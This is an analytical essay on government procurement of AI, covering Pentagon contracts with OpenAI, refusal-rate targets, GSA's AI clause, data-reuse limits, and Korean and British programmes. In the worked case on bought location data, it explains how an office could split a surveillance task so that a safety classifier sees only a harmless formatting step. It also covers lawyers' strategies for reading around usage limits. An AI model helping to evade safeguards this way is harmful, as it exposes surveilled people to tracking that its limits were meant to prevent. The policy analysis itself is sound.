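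ITZine's *OpenAI согласовало использование своих ИИ‑моделей в сети Пентагона*, a Russian report on OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon, relays the government's claim that it offered Anthropic the same conditions. Jeremy Lewin, a US official responsible for foreign aid, wrote that the Pentagon's contracts cite existing legal authorities and include safety mechanisms that both sides accept. The general approach may well have been the same, but it would not have satisfied Anthropic, which objected to relying on existing law.

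Tillipman finds it ironic that the Pentagon, which had objected to a private company constraining the military's use of AI, appears to have given OpenAI control over classifiers that OpenAI can update on its own. The Pentagon might reply that it can accept a technical safeguard as long as no company claims the authority to overrule its lawyers. OpenAI takes a similar position. In principles published in July, quoted by Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it said that companies should "help inform those decisions, not make them alone", and it supported legislation on the riskiest military uses. But a company that controls the classifiers has to make some of those decisions every day.

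### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

OpenAI's control of its safety stack would also matter less if it had promised the Pentagon a model that rarely refuses. The contract document with the phrase "minimal refusal rates", described earlier as an example of a bad performance target, is labelled P00003 and expands the 2025 prototype agreement. On 6 February 2026, three weeks before the deal on classified networks, OpenAI and the government signed a separate paper recording OpenAI's agreement to an expanded version with the same label.

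The Intercept had reason to treat the document as final, because none of the papers the government released was marked as a draft. A government lawyer at first confirmed that it was the signed version. After The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to investigate.

Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon research official, suggested that "stray voltage or wires crossing" might explain the release. According to TechRadar's *The Pentagon reportedly asked OpenAI to provide an AI*, he said he would look into how the document had passed review. In its denial, OpenAI confirmed part of the story, saying that the Pentagon proposed the phrase and removed it after OpenAI objected.

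The 6 February signature doesn't show that OpenAI accepted the phrase, because the signed version of P00003 may differ from the one The Intercept received. The redacted 27 February amendment doesn't resolve this, and neither side has published the final wording of P00003.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute read the phrase as probably meaning "little or no safeguards". It could also refer only to legitimate requests. For example, OpenAI's public chatbot refuses to help select targets for strikes, which is sensible for the public but would hinder an air force planner.

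A well-drafted refusal target would measure only mistaken refusals. Suppose officials send a model 100,000 requests a month, and 500 of them ask for something the contract forbids. A model that made no mistakes would refuse those 500, for a refusal rate of 0.5%. If the contract required a rate below 0.2%, the model would have to answer more than 300 forbidden requests. The parties could instead agree on a set of legitimate requests, of which the model must answer 99%, and a set of forbidden requests, which it must refuse. This would give the military a useful model without requiring the developer to give up its limits.

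### The agreements of May 2026

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements for classified networks with seven companies: SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services and Reflection. Valinsky reports in *Pentagon strikes deals with 7 Big Tech companies after shunning Anthropic* that the Pentagon said it would put their tools to "lawful operational use". The word "operational" might limit the permission to military operations, or it might add nothing. The phrase comes from an announcement, which is weak evidence of what the contracts provide.

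The wording shows that the Pentagon had kept lawfulness as its public standard, and that seven suppliers were willing to be named in an announcement that used it. In February, more than 100 Google employees had asked the company's chief scientist for limits like Anthropic's. The phrase in the announcement contains no such limits, and the government has not released Google's classified agreement. The Intercept found no "System Oversight" section in the Google and xAI papers it received, but those papers concern earlier stages of the work, so the classified agreements may have one.

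OpenAI appears not to have changed its position. Its July principles repeat the three limits and present them as part of its existing contracts, and its spokesman told The Intercept in September that the signed agreement reflects them. Nvidia and Reflection make open models, whose use is harder for a developer to control. If the Pentagon runs such a model on its own computers, it can remove the safeguards or train the model to refuse fewer requests. The supplier then has to rely on its licence and on the government's honesty.

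### A worked case: bought location data

Suppose the security office of a US military base buys a year of phone location records from a data broker, covering two million people in a nearby city. The office wants to use the model to find everyone who attended protests outside the base, work out where they live, and list any other protests they attended. Its lawyers conclude that the purchase and the analysis are legal. Fortune (2026) describes the legality of large-scale analysis of Americans' data as murky, so other lawyers might disagree.

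If the developer's policy governs and forbids covert tracking, the office has to ask for an exception. The developer will probably refuse, and the lawyers' opinion makes no difference. If Congress later expressly authorised such analysis, the policy would still forbid it. The developer could also change its mind, perhaps to win a larger contract, and the people in the data would have no say. The exception Anthropic requested would have removed that risk by putting the limit in the contract. But the office might then have argued that studying a few hundred protesters in one city is not "mass" surveillance.

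Under an "any lawful use" term, the office can start the search the same day. The developer can't object and may never find out. If Congress banned the purchase of location data, the term would no longer permit the search once the ban took effect. Until then, a protester would have to discover the search before challenging it in court.

OpenAI's terms combine any lawful use with developer control, and the March additions appear to forbid the search because it involves tracking Americans with commercially acquired data. In comments that thezvi reproduces, Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the US Army, imagined how he would get round the wording as an "evil" Pentagon lawyer. He would argue that "surveillance" has its technical meaning from FISA, which concerns the interception of communications, so analysing purchased records isn't surveillance. He found "tracking" and "monitoring" harder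 to get round. He would say that both words imply following someone over time, and that a single question, such as who visited a certain mosque and booked a trip to New York, does neither. He would also argue that the phrase "the Department understands" sounds weaker than a plain prohibition. Carson thought the new language was a welcome improvement if officials apply it in good faith.

The base's request is harder to defend than Carson's example because it involves tracking the same people through a year of protests. If the lawyers approved it anyway, OpenAI's classifiers might block it. The office would then claim its right to use the model for all lawful purposes, OpenAI would claim its discretion over the safety stack, and the outcome would depend on an unpublished provision. The office could also avoid this dispute by using ordinary database software to find 400 protesters in the records,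 then giving the model only their names and addresses to format as a report. A classifier that processes only this last step would have little reason to block it. If OpenAI found out months later, it could end the agreement, but the office would still have the list.

A clause written for this case could do better than any of the three designs alone. It could bar the office from using the model at any stage of work that analyses, without a warrant, location records of people in the United States, even if buying the records is legal. It could also let the developer keep a block in place while lawyers from both sides settle a dispute within, say, five days. This clause would be much narrower than a ban on mass domestic surveillance, so it should be easier for the government to accept, and nobody would have to decide what "surveillance" or "mass" means.

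## What data, disclosure and oversight duties can a buyer write in?

Apart from use restrictions, which bind the government, most non-price conditions bind the developer. An agency can test the model with its own questions, forbid the developer to reuse agency data, and require a record of what the model did and notice of changes and security failures. Each duty requires the developer to commit staff, run separate systems or give up opportunities, and the developer will try to make up for this by charging a higher price.

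GSA's contract clause 552.239-7001 is the fullest American attempt to write these duties down. GSA rewrote it twice in 2026 after suppliers objected, so its history shows which duties suppliers resist.

### Three versions of one clause

GSA published the first full draft of its AI clause on 6 March 2026 and planned to add the clause to the Multiple Award Schedule within weeks. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) notes that the draft followed the government's public break with Anthropic. Suppliers protested, and GSA delayed the clause and extended the comment period to 3 April, according to GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026). A second draft came out on 17 June and drew more than 75 comments over the summer.

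GSA issued the final text on 28 September as a class deviation, an agency-wide departure from its own purchasing regulation. Will explains in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) that the clause remains policy until GSA rescinds it or completes a formal rulemaking. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that the clause took effect on 19 October for new GSA solicitations and that officials may also add it to existing contracts. The law firm Wiley reported in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) that GSA planned to add it to the Schedule in an update on 6 November.

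OpenAI's new OneGov agreement, which incorporates GSA's data-protection terms for AI, took effect on 1 October, three days after GSA issued the final text. The timing suggests the agreement uses that text, but the two sides presumably negotiated over the summer and could have worked from the June draft.

The table compares GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), with the later versions. Its descriptions of the later versions come from Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) and Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). LLM stands for large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude.

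| Term | 6 March draft | 17 June draft | Final text, 28 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | All AI capabilities | LLMs that process government data, with exceptions for incidental use | Purchases in which an LLM is a "material feature" and handles government data directly |
| Licence | Irrevocable for the contract's duration, for any lawful government purpose | Narrower | A licence to use the LLM |
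| Refusals | No refusals based on the supplier's discretionary policies | Ban removed | No reported return of the ban |
| Neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to keep the system truthful and nonpartisan | A firm duty, with a ban on building in partisan bias | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
| Origin | American AI only, with no foreign components | Maximise use of LLMs from US-incorporated companies | Maximise use of US systems, with some relief for open-source components |
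| Data ownership | Government owns inputs, outputs, logs and improvements derived from them | Supplier keeps its background data "in its original form" | Supplier also keeps modified background data and general capability gains |
| Trade secrets | No exemption from documentation duties | Exemption added | No reported change |
| Decommissioning costs | Supplier pays all reasonable costs if it loses the contract over neutrality | Capped | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

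### The licence and the ban on refusals

The March draft would have given civilian agencies much of what the Pentagon had demanded from Anthropic. It combined a licence for "any lawful Government purpose" with a rule that the system must not refuse a request because of the developer's own policies. The developer would not have had to retrain the model or change its weights, so the rule would have applied mainly to the classifiers and instructions around the model.

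In *The GSA's Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer*, Tillipman (2026) pointed out that the draft's ban on blocking answers under discretionary policies conflicted with its demand for truthful answers. Developers often block a medical or legal question because they expect the model to give a confident wrong answer. Removing the block would make answers less accurate, but if the developer kept it, an official could call the block a forbidden discretionary policy. The draft also didn't specify who would bear the loss when an agency relied on a bad answer.

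A supplier has to include that uncertainty in its price. Suppose a developer's safeguards block 10,000 requests a year from one agency, and 2% of those requests would produce wrong answers if they were unblocked. If each wrong answer costs the agency $5,000, the expected loss is $1 million a year, and a developer that might have to pay it would raise its price by up to $1 million. The developer would charge nothing extra if the contract made the agency responsible for answers to requests the agency had asked it to unblock.

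GSA dropped the ban and cut back the licence in June, according to Wiley's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause*. But the final clause still overrides any conflicting commercial agreement, so a developer's acceptable use policy applies only where it is compatible with the clause. Mondaq expects industry complaints about this to continue, because commercial purchasing under FAR Part 12 is supposed to start from the supplier's ordinary terms.

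### American models and neutral answers

GSA had less freedom over two of the most disputed terms, because they come from White House policy. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the rules for how federal agencies buy AI in memorandum M-25-22. That memorandum and its companion on how agencies use AI, M-25-21, call for "maximizing the use" of AI products developed and produced in the United States. A later memorandum, M-26-04, applies a July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which allows agencies to buy only models that follow "unbiased AI principles". M-25-22 also discourages lock-in, so GSA's clause requires suppliers to let agencies export their data in open or standard formats.

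The March draft turned OMB's preference for American products into a ban on foreign ones, including any component that a non-US entity had made or controlled. Few AI products could easily pass that test, because most combine open-source parts with work by engineers in several countries. Tillipman asked whether a model would still be American if a US company had trained it on data processed overseas. GSA went back to a preference in June.

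Open models remained a problem. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, listed Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia among the companies that objected to the possible exclusion of open-source AI. In the final text, GSA excused suppliers from passing the foreign-control terms down to fully open models, whose makers publish the training data and code as well as the weights. The exemption does not cover models with only their weights published, which include many of the best-known open models, so it may be narrower than it looks.

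A sourcing rule raises the price whenever the preferred product costs more. If a supplier had to process the disability agency's 2 billion tokens a month on an American model at $4 per million instead of a foreign open model at $1, the monthly cost would rise from $2,000 to $8,000. The government may reasonably decide that protection from foreign control is worth the extra $6,000. If the rule is a duty to maximise American use rather than a ban on foreign models, the government can also decide that a particular task doesn't justify the expense.

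The neutrality term became stricter before GSA softened it. The March draft required commercial efforts to keep a system truthful and free of "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion". The June version dropped the softer wording and prohibited suppliers from introducing partisan bias through training data, system prompts or other settings. By September, GSA had removed most of this. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) takes its title from the reaction of Tillipman, who said the change reflected how technically and contractually unworkable the requirement had been.

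Some of the vagueness remains. The government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase that Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said she could not define. She worried that officials might label content ideological to reject a supplier. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told Will that an administration could still read the new wording broadly, but he thought the shorter version left less room for political abuse.

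The cap on decommissioning costs reduces how much this vagueness adds to the price. Suppose an agency places a $1 million order, ends it for cause because the supplier breached the neutrality principles, and spends $2 million moving to another system. The supplier would have owed the full $2 million under the March draft, but owes at most $250,000 under the final clause. A supplier that puts the chance of such a termination at 5% would add $100,000 to its price under the draft and $12,500 under the final clause. Neither increase would improve the model's answers, so the cap was probably one of GSA's better concessions.

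### What a developer may learn from government data

Under all three versions, the developer may use government data to perform the contract and support the service, and needs written permission for almost any other use. It may not use the data for advertising or to train models for other customers. Executive Gov's *GSA Memo Sets Data Safeguarding Rules for Contractor LLMs* (2026) adds that the developer may not sell the data to third parties.

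The training ban should add little to the price, because most large developers already promise business customers something similar. The records that a service generates as people use it are harder to deal with. Tillipman calls the revealing part of these records "data dust". Even without training on any documents, a developer can use the records to see which tasks officials abandon, which features they return to and where the model fails. That knowledge could help it design products, prepare bids and set renewal prices.

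Yet a developer needs some of the same records to keep the service running. The March and June drafts therefore excluded technical data, such as token counts and processing times, unless it contained "government usage context". Neither draft defined that phrase. Tillipman (2026), in *The Most Important Phrase in GSA’s Revised AI Clause Has No Definition*, objected that the same token count could be classified either way. The developer would classify each record first, inside its own systems, and nothing required it to document its decision. By the time an official asked, the developer might already have reused or deleted the record.

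Her proposed definition consists of three questions about a record or pattern:

1. Is it, in its present form, a product of the government's use of the system under the contract?
2. Does it show something about the government's own work, and not only about the system's performance?
3. If no single record does that, could someone reasonably draw a material inference from all of them together about activities, workloads, priorities or methods that the government has not made public?

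Suppose a developer's logs show that requests from a small trade office tripled over two weeks, mostly through a tool for comparing long documents. The answer to the first question is yes, because the log entries would not exist if the office had not used the tool. The answer to the second is less certain, because the office could have a big case or could just have finished training its staff. But other logs show that nearly all the documents were in Portuguese and that staff repeatedly searched for steel prices. Together, these records suggest that the office is preparing an unannounced case about steel from Brazil. The answer to the third question is therefore yes, and the pattern counts as government data.

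The developer could still use the records to add server capacity for the office, because that is part of supplying the service, but it could not pass them to its sales team. If it recorded only the total load on a server shared by hundreds of customers, the spike could not be picked out and the record would be ordinary technical data.

In the final clause, GSA adopted a definition very close to this test. Tillipman had also asked GSA to decide whether to judge a record by what it reveals about one agency or about the whole government, and how significant an inference must be to count as material. The published definition refers to "the Government" and to a "material inference", so officials and suppliers can still disagree about both. Mondaq reports that metadata and logs no longer count as outputs under the clause. This change presumably doesn't apply to logs that meet the new test, since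 otherwise the definition would protect very little.

Lessons are even harder to classify than records. Tillipman gives the example of a contract that requires a supplier to study where officials abandon a workflow. While improving the workflow for the agency, the supplier learns a general design principle that it could apply to its commercial product. The final clause lets suppliers keep "general capability gains" that do not derive from or reveal government data. But a principle learned by studying officials arguably does derive from their data, and the exemption covers who owns the improvement, not whether the supplier may use it. Tillipman suggests borrowing from the rules on conflicts of interest. If the same engineers handled government data and worked on the commercial product, the government could presume misuse, and the supplier could rebut this with dated plans or evidence that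 separate teams did the work.

Separate teams and storage cost money, but the cost per user falls quickly as more users are covered. Suppose a developer spends $2 million a year on separate systems for government logs. That is $200 per user if one agency with 10,000 employees demands them, and $2 per user if the same rules cover a million. A standard clause for all civilian agencies is therefore much cheaper per user than similar protections negotiated agency by agency.

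The government owns custom developments, such as a version of the model adjusted to one agency's work, and the supplier may not sell them to anyone else. If a custom tool costs $1 million to build and the supplier expects to earn $600,000 by adapting it for state governments, the supplier could offer it to the first agency for $400,000. An agency that insists on exclusivity has to pay the full $1 million. Secrecy may justify the extra $600,000 for a tool that detects fraud, but for one that summarises public meetings the agency would do better to give up exclusivity in return for the lower price. The March draft allowed this trade because the two sides could revise the ownership terms in each order, but they could not revise the rules on neutrality, American sourcing or testing.

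### Records, human review and tests

An official can check a model's work only if the system keeps a record of it. The final clause requires a "commercially reasonable" way for people to oversee the model, intervene and trace what happened. If the system searches files or carries out several steps before answering, it must summarize the steps it records. MeriTalk notes that the developer doesn't have to explain the model's internal reasoning. In March, GSA had wanted more, including the reasons for sending a request to one model rather than another and links to every source.

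At the disability agency, such a record might show that the model opened only four of the five medical letters in a claimant's file, so the officer would know to read the fifth. At 200 kilobytes each, the records for 40,000 claims a month would take up 8 gigabytes, which costs almost nothing to store. Reading them all, at two minutes per claim and $50 an hour, would cost about $67,000 a month, more than eight times the agency's $8,000 bill for tokens. Checking a random 5% would cost about $3,300 but miss most individual errors. The duty to supply records therefore adds little to the developer's price, but it won't help the agency much unless the agency also budgets for reviewers.

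The clause also limits which of the developer's staff may look at government data. The March draft required "eyes off" handling, under which people could read the data only when strictly necessary to supply the service or respond to an incident, and the government could see a log of every access. This protects confidentiality but makes it harder for a developer to discover that an agency is breaking the contract's limits on use. Classifiers can still flag suspicious requests, but an engineer would need a permitted reason to read a flagged conversation. An agreement that contains both "eyes off" handling and limits on use should state whether the developer's staff may read data to investigate a suspected breach of those limits.

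The government may run its own automated benchmarks on the system it has bought. The March draft did not require it to reveal the questions or methods. Secrecy protects the test, but Tillipman objected to officials making serious decisions without explaining their basis. She recommended structured evaluations with defined criteria and a process for fixing problems. An agency could follow this advice by publishing the pass mark and a few sample questions while keeping the actual test questions secret.

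By contrast, GSA broadened what the government may do after a test. The first two versions let the government suspend use until the supplier resolved performance problems. The final version lets it suspend use "at any time". How much this costs a developer depends on the form of payment. Under a metered agreement with no minimum commitment, like OpenAI's new OneGov deal, an agency can already stop using the model whenever it wants, so the right adds almost nothing to the developer's risk. Under a contract for $1 million a year in which payment stops during a suspension, a developer that expects a 10% chance of losing half a year's revenue would want about $50,000 more.

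Some promises are difficult to verify with tests or logs. If a developer secretly trained a commercial model on government data, it would do so in its own training systems, where an agency's benchmarks would not detect it. The March draft relied on "existing commercial documentation" to show compliance. Providing existing documents costs a developer little, and the June exemption for trade secrets lowered the cost of compliance further. These documents are also weak evidence, because developers write them for customers. An agency that seriously fears misuse would need the audit right described earlier, with inspectors who can examine training records, and should expect to pay more for it.

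### Notice of changes and incidents

The final clause sets several deadlines for reporting problems to the government. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) lists most of them, and Will describes the seven-day rule.

| Event | Deadline for notice |
|---|---|
| The supplier plans to add or replace an LLM | 30 days beforehand |
| The company behind the model announces its retirement | 5 business days after that announcement |
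| A change materially weakens safeguards, performance or truthfulness, or increases bias | 7 days |
| The supplier learns of a material violation of the clause | 72 hours |
| A security incident may affect government data | 72 hours after discovery, then daily updates |

The seven-day notice may arrive after the damage has begun, because the March draft counted the seven days from when the supplier identified the effect of the change. Suppose a developer alters a system prompt on a Monday, notices that Friday that the model's summaries have become less accurate, and tells the agency a week later. By then, the disability agency will have processed nearly 15,000 claims with the worse version. An agency that needs earlier warning could require the developer to test every change on a set of the agency's cases before introducing it, or to keep the agency's version of the model fixed, though either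 requirement would raise the price.

The March draft also required suppliers to make reasonable efforts to give the government access to both the old and new models before retiring the old one, for 30 days after a major update and 15 days after a minor one. A small supplier that builds on someone else's model can't always promise this, so the final clause requires only best efforts to provide the successor when another company retires the model.

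GSA narrowed the incident-reporting duty after the June draft, which required suppliers to report any incident at any company that handled government data, even if the incident had no connection to that data. The final version covers incidents that affect an LLM used under the contract and may also affect the data's confidentiality, integrity or availability. For cloud services approved by FedRAMP, the federal security programme, a report already filed under other federal rules can count if it contains substantially the same information and the contracting officer gets a copy. This saves suppliers from reporting the same incident twice, without any loss to the government.

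### Small suppliers and upstream developers

Agencies often buy AI from a company that has built a product on another developer's model. The March draft made the company with the government contract responsible for whether all its AI suppliers followed the clause, including developers it dealt with only under a standard commercial agreement. Tillipman called this a "David and Goliath problem". A small firm selling a document tool built on Claude, for example, would have to ensure that Anthropic complied.

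The small firm could also face a lawsuit under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its loss, plus penalties, from a supplier that knowingly makes a false claim for payment. If a court treated the whole value of a $2 million contract as the loss, the firm would owe $6 million. Even a 1% chance of that adds $60,000 to the expected cost of the contract, before lawyers' fees.

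In June GSA tried to divide the duties more precisely by defining four roles (developer, operator, integrator and service provider), each with its own terms. The law firm PilieroMazza (2026) judged that the clause now covered fewer suppliers but placed "far more detailed and enforceable" duties on them. The contractors' association PSC (2026) welcomed the narrower licence and the protection of suppliers' intellectual property, but considered the duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". The final version largely follows that principle by covering subcontractors that handle government data while designing, developing, deploying or running the system.

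Fixed compliance costs still favour large companies. If lawyers, reporting systems and supplier checks cost $300,000 a year, they take 30% of a firm's government sales if those total $1 million, and 0.3% if they total $100 million. An agency could reduce small firms' disadvantage by paying for compliance as a separate item, or by letting them rely on the upstream developer's certificates. The final clause should help because it accepts existing security audits and subcontractors' attestations as evidence of due diligence.

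At a July listening session, GSA officials said they wanted a clause that would protect the public's data while letting agencies adopt AI quickly (Alston & Bird, 2026). A GSA spokesperson said the final changes reduced duplicate work and made the terms more commercially workable. Palantir had called for GSA to withdraw the rule entirely, and the Alliance for Digital Innovation, a technology industry group, told Will that several parts of the final text could still keep companies out of the government market.

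Tillipman acknowledges a good argument for a demanding standard clause, which is that most agencies lack the expertise to negotiate these protections themselves. She would rather build that expertise, but training thousands of contracting officers takes years, and agencies are signing AI contracts now. A common minimum therefore seems justified for duties that nearly every agency needs, such as incident reporting and limits on data reuse. The case is weaker for terms whose value varies greatly between agencies, such as exclusive ownership of custom tools.

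### The European model clauses

European public bodies can use voluntary model clauses, which a community of public buyers backed by the European Commission updated in March 2025. The full version is for systems that the EU's AI Act treats as high-risk, such as those that help decide who gets a public benefit. A lighter version covers other systems. Buyers attach the clauses to a main contract, which covers price, liability and most intellectual property questions.

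The full version sets stricter requirements than GSA's clause for how a supplier builds and controls its system. The supplier must manage risks throughout the system's life, meet standards for the quality of its training data, and cooperate with audits by the buyer or on the buyer's behalf. The buyer may also list the system in a public register. But GSA's clause covers a model's national origin, the ownership of custom work and tests for ideological content, none of which has a close equivalent in the European text.

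The European clauses also require the supplier to help the buyer explain to an affected person how the system reached a particular decision. GSA's clause gives officials a summary of the model's steps but gives a rejected claimant nothing directly. Suppose 1% of the disability agency's 40,000 monthly claimants asked for an explanation, and each request took the supplier an hour at $100. The duty would cost $40,000 a month, five times the agency's bill for tokens. A supplier that had to include this in a fixed fee would assume a high number of requests, because it can't predict how many people will ask. The agency would probably spend less by paying an agreed price per explanation, and the supplier would then have no reason to discourage requests.

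## What public-interest terms can be attached, and have they worked?

Public-interest terms are contract duties that serve people other than the buyer. The European duty to explain a decision, for example, mainly helps claimants, who never signed the contract. A developer might also agree to release a model openly, give university researchers access, publish its safety tests, share unexpected profits, keep a product affordable, train workers or invest in a region. The buyer pays for these terms through the price, while other people get most of the benefit. An agency guarding its own budget will therefore tend to ask for too few, while a minister who wants an impressive announcement may ask for too many.

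### What the law lets a government demand

The European Union's main procurement law, Directive 2014/24, lets public buyers give marks for social and environmental benefits, but only if these relate to the subject matter of the contract, meaning the goods, works or services being bought. The same limit applies to conditions on how the supplier carries out the work. The link can be to any stage of a product's life, including production methods that leave no trace in the finished product. In a 2012 case under the previous directive, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that a Dutch province could award points for fair-trade coffee in its vending machines, because the criterion concerned the coffee it was buying. But a buyer may not require a supplier to adopt a general social responsibility policy.

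Suppose a city buys a model to answer residents' questions about housing benefit. The city could give bidders marks for publishing accuracy tests of that service, or require the supplier to train the city's staff. It could probably also ask how the developer tested the underlying model for safety, since training the model is a stage of production. It could not make the developer test every other model it sells, or pay for a computing course at the local university. A rule favouring local companies would usually also breach the EU's ban on discriminating between suppliers from different member states.

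The European Commission scheduled for 2026 a proposal to revise the procurement directives, and its president had promised a preference for European products in strategic sectors. That preference would help a government buy a European model, but it would not by itself let the government attach duties unrelated to the purchase.

American law has no single rule like this, but an agency needs legal authority for each condition it imposes. A 1949 statute lets the president set purchasing policy to make procurement economical and efficient. In 2021 and 2022, federal courts blocked a COVID-19 vaccination requirement for contractors' employees after finding that it probably exceeded that power. Requiring an AI developer to share research with universities could face the same objection if it didn't benefit the agency's own purchase.

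The Constitution also limits conditions that affect speech. Congress had required organisations that received HIV funding to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down the requirement as applied to American groups. It distinguished conditions that define what a programme pays for from conditions that use the money to control speech outside the programme. A government could therefore require a safety report on a model it funds, but a developer would have a good case against having to endorse the government's views on AI throughout its business. The ruling is less useful to a company that objects to sharing profits or building in a certain place, because those duties do not normally restrict speech.

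Grants and subsidised computing leave governments more room than purchases do, because the public benefit can itself be what the programme pays for.

### South Korea: computing power in return for open models

In June 2025, South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT opened a competition for domestic foundation models (general-purpose models that other products can build on). The ministry planned to choose up to five teams and then cut them to two, according to AI Matters' *South Korea Launches Ambitious Project to Build Homegrown AI Model Rivaling ChatGPT*. The teams had to aim for 95% of the performance of the best models released in the previous six months.

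Asia Business Daily's *High Scores for In-House Model Development and Open Source Policies* reports that the ministry offered teams either 512 of Nvidia's B200 chips or 1,024 of its older H100s. The ministry set aside 10 billion won for shared training data and 20 billion won for broadcast video, and gave each team another 2.8 billion won (about $2 million) for its own data. It also offered to pay the salaries and research costs of foreign researchers recruited by one team, Upstage. SK Telecom and Naver Cloud got no chips at first because they were leasing chips to the project.

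The teams themselves proposed letting other companies use their models commercially, and the ministry gave them high marks for it. This works much like the scoring auctions described earlier.

| Date | Decision | Teams left |
|---|---|---|
| 4 August 2025 | The ministry selects LG AI Research, Naver Cloud, NC AI, SK Telecom and Upstage | 5 |
| 15 January 2026 | It cuts Naver Cloud and NC AI | 3 |
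| After the January cut | It adds Motif Technologies in an extra round | 4 |
| 18 August 2026 | It cuts Motif | 3 |
| February 2027 (planned) | It chooses the finalists | 2 |

The ministry had planned to cut one team at a time. Digital Today's *Govt launches repechage for sovereign AI foundation model project after first review* reports that the ministry cut two in January and held an extra round to replace the second.

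#### Did the models become more open?

LG offers the clearest comparison. The licence for its earlier model EXAONE 4.0, reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB's *EXAONE AI Model License Agreement 1.2*, is non-commercial. On 31 July 2026 LG released K-EXAONE 2.0, its second model under the programme. LG AI Research says it moved the licence to Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that allows unrestricted commercial use. The model has 750 billion parameters, more than three times as many as LG's first model for the programme.

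LG might have opened its models anyway, since Chinese developers were already giving away strong ones. But the timing fits the programme's incentives, because LG changed the licence less than three weeks before the ministry announced who would stay in the competition. The Apache licence is irrevocable for anyone who complies with it, so LG can't withdraw the version it has released, even if it leaves the programme, but the licence doesn't oblige LG to open its next model.

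Motif went further in its application by promising to release its weights, its code and the libraries that make the model run efficiently, according to Asia Business Daily's *Motif Technologies Selected in Additional Dokpamo Call, Aiming for "World-Class AI"*. It received 768 B200 chips. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, later praised the Korean programme as a good example of government open-source policy.

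#### The race to 95%

The teams have come closer to the best models but remain well short of the 95% target. *독자 AI모델 업스테이지·SKT·LG 3곳 다음 단계 진출…모티프는 고배*, a Korean news report, gives scores from an index published by the company Artificial Analysis. In January the best model in the world scored 51 and the best Korean model scored 32, or 63% as much. By August the scores were 63 and 47, or 75%. Reaching 95% in August would have taken a score of about 60.

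The score of 47 belonged to Motif, the team that the ministry cut that month. The scoring rule helps explain the cut. The Korea Times' *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (2026) reports that benchmarks counted for 40 points, expert reviews for 35 and user evaluations for 25. The best and worst teams were only 4 points apart on benchmarks and 5 apart in the user evaluation, so a team that led on benchmarks could lose its whole advantage by coming last in the user evaluation. The ministry said Motif had done somewhat worse than the others on usability and practical application.

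Motif filed an objection. A ministry official replied that usefulness had more weight because of the project's purpose, and that the ministry had agreed the weights with the companies and published them beforehand, according to *배경훈 "독파모 평가 방식 재검토"…3차 평가 '무빙 타깃' 적용* (서, 2026). If so, the ministry kept to its announced rule, as a scoring auction requires. But the programme had a headline performance target, and it dropped the participant that scored highest on the index the ministry cited. The minister said the same day that the government would review the evaluation method, and officials plan to adjust the third-round criteria as the technology changes.

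#### The government's side of the bargain

The three remaining teams were to share more computing support, up from 768 chips to about 1,000. The government then proposed a separate programme for frontier models, with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) in next year's budget. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea splits AI push into two tracks* reports that 3.85 trillion won of this would buy computing capacity and that the ministry had not decided how to distribute it.

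The companies worried that the government would abandon the first competition. Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung pointed out that the application guidelines had always allowed the government to adjust or suspend support depending on its budget. The teams had therefore accepted elimination rounds and promised open models in return for support that the state could reduce. Segye Ilbo's *‘독파모’ 산업특화 재편… 챗GPT 맞설 프런티어 모델 키운다* reports that officials first said support for the two finalists might change, but later said the supply of chips would continue as planned. An employee of one participating start-up complained that companies alone carry the risk when policy shifts. The Korea Times' *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (2026) reports that doubts remained about whether the winners would get everything the government had first promised.

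A developer that expects such changes will ask for more support at the start, or promise less. Suppose a company values the promised computing at $50 million and would lose $40 million in sales by releasing its model openly, for a net gain of $10 million. If it sees a 30% chance that the government will cut half the support, the expected value of the computing falls to $42.5 million and the gain to $2.5 million. If it puts the chance above 40%, it would lose money by taking part. The government could get the same open release for less money by making its promise firmer.

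The new programme may make openness more expensive. 안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진*, reports that Ryu wants private investors to match about 5 trillion won of government money, and that the state would invest in the developer rather than lend it chips. An equity stake could earn the public a share of later profits. But private investors will want a return too, and that would be harder to earn if the finished model were given away under a licence like LG's.

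### British memoranda

Britain has sought public benefits through non-binding memoranda with developers. The memorandum with OpenAI, signed in July 2025, covers possible investment in data centres, an expansion of the company's London office and an exchange of technical information with the AI Security Institute. The one with Google DeepMind, from December 2025, gives British scientists priority access to several of the company's research models and includes plans for an automated materials laboratory in Britain in 2026.

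The two differ in how easily the public can check them. Anyone can see whether a laboratory opened on time, and scientists can report whether they got access. But a company can fulfil a promise to explore an investment by holding a few meetings. In a paid contract, the government could attach a number and a date to such a promise, for example free access for 500 university researchers by 1 June 2027, with a refund for each month's delay.

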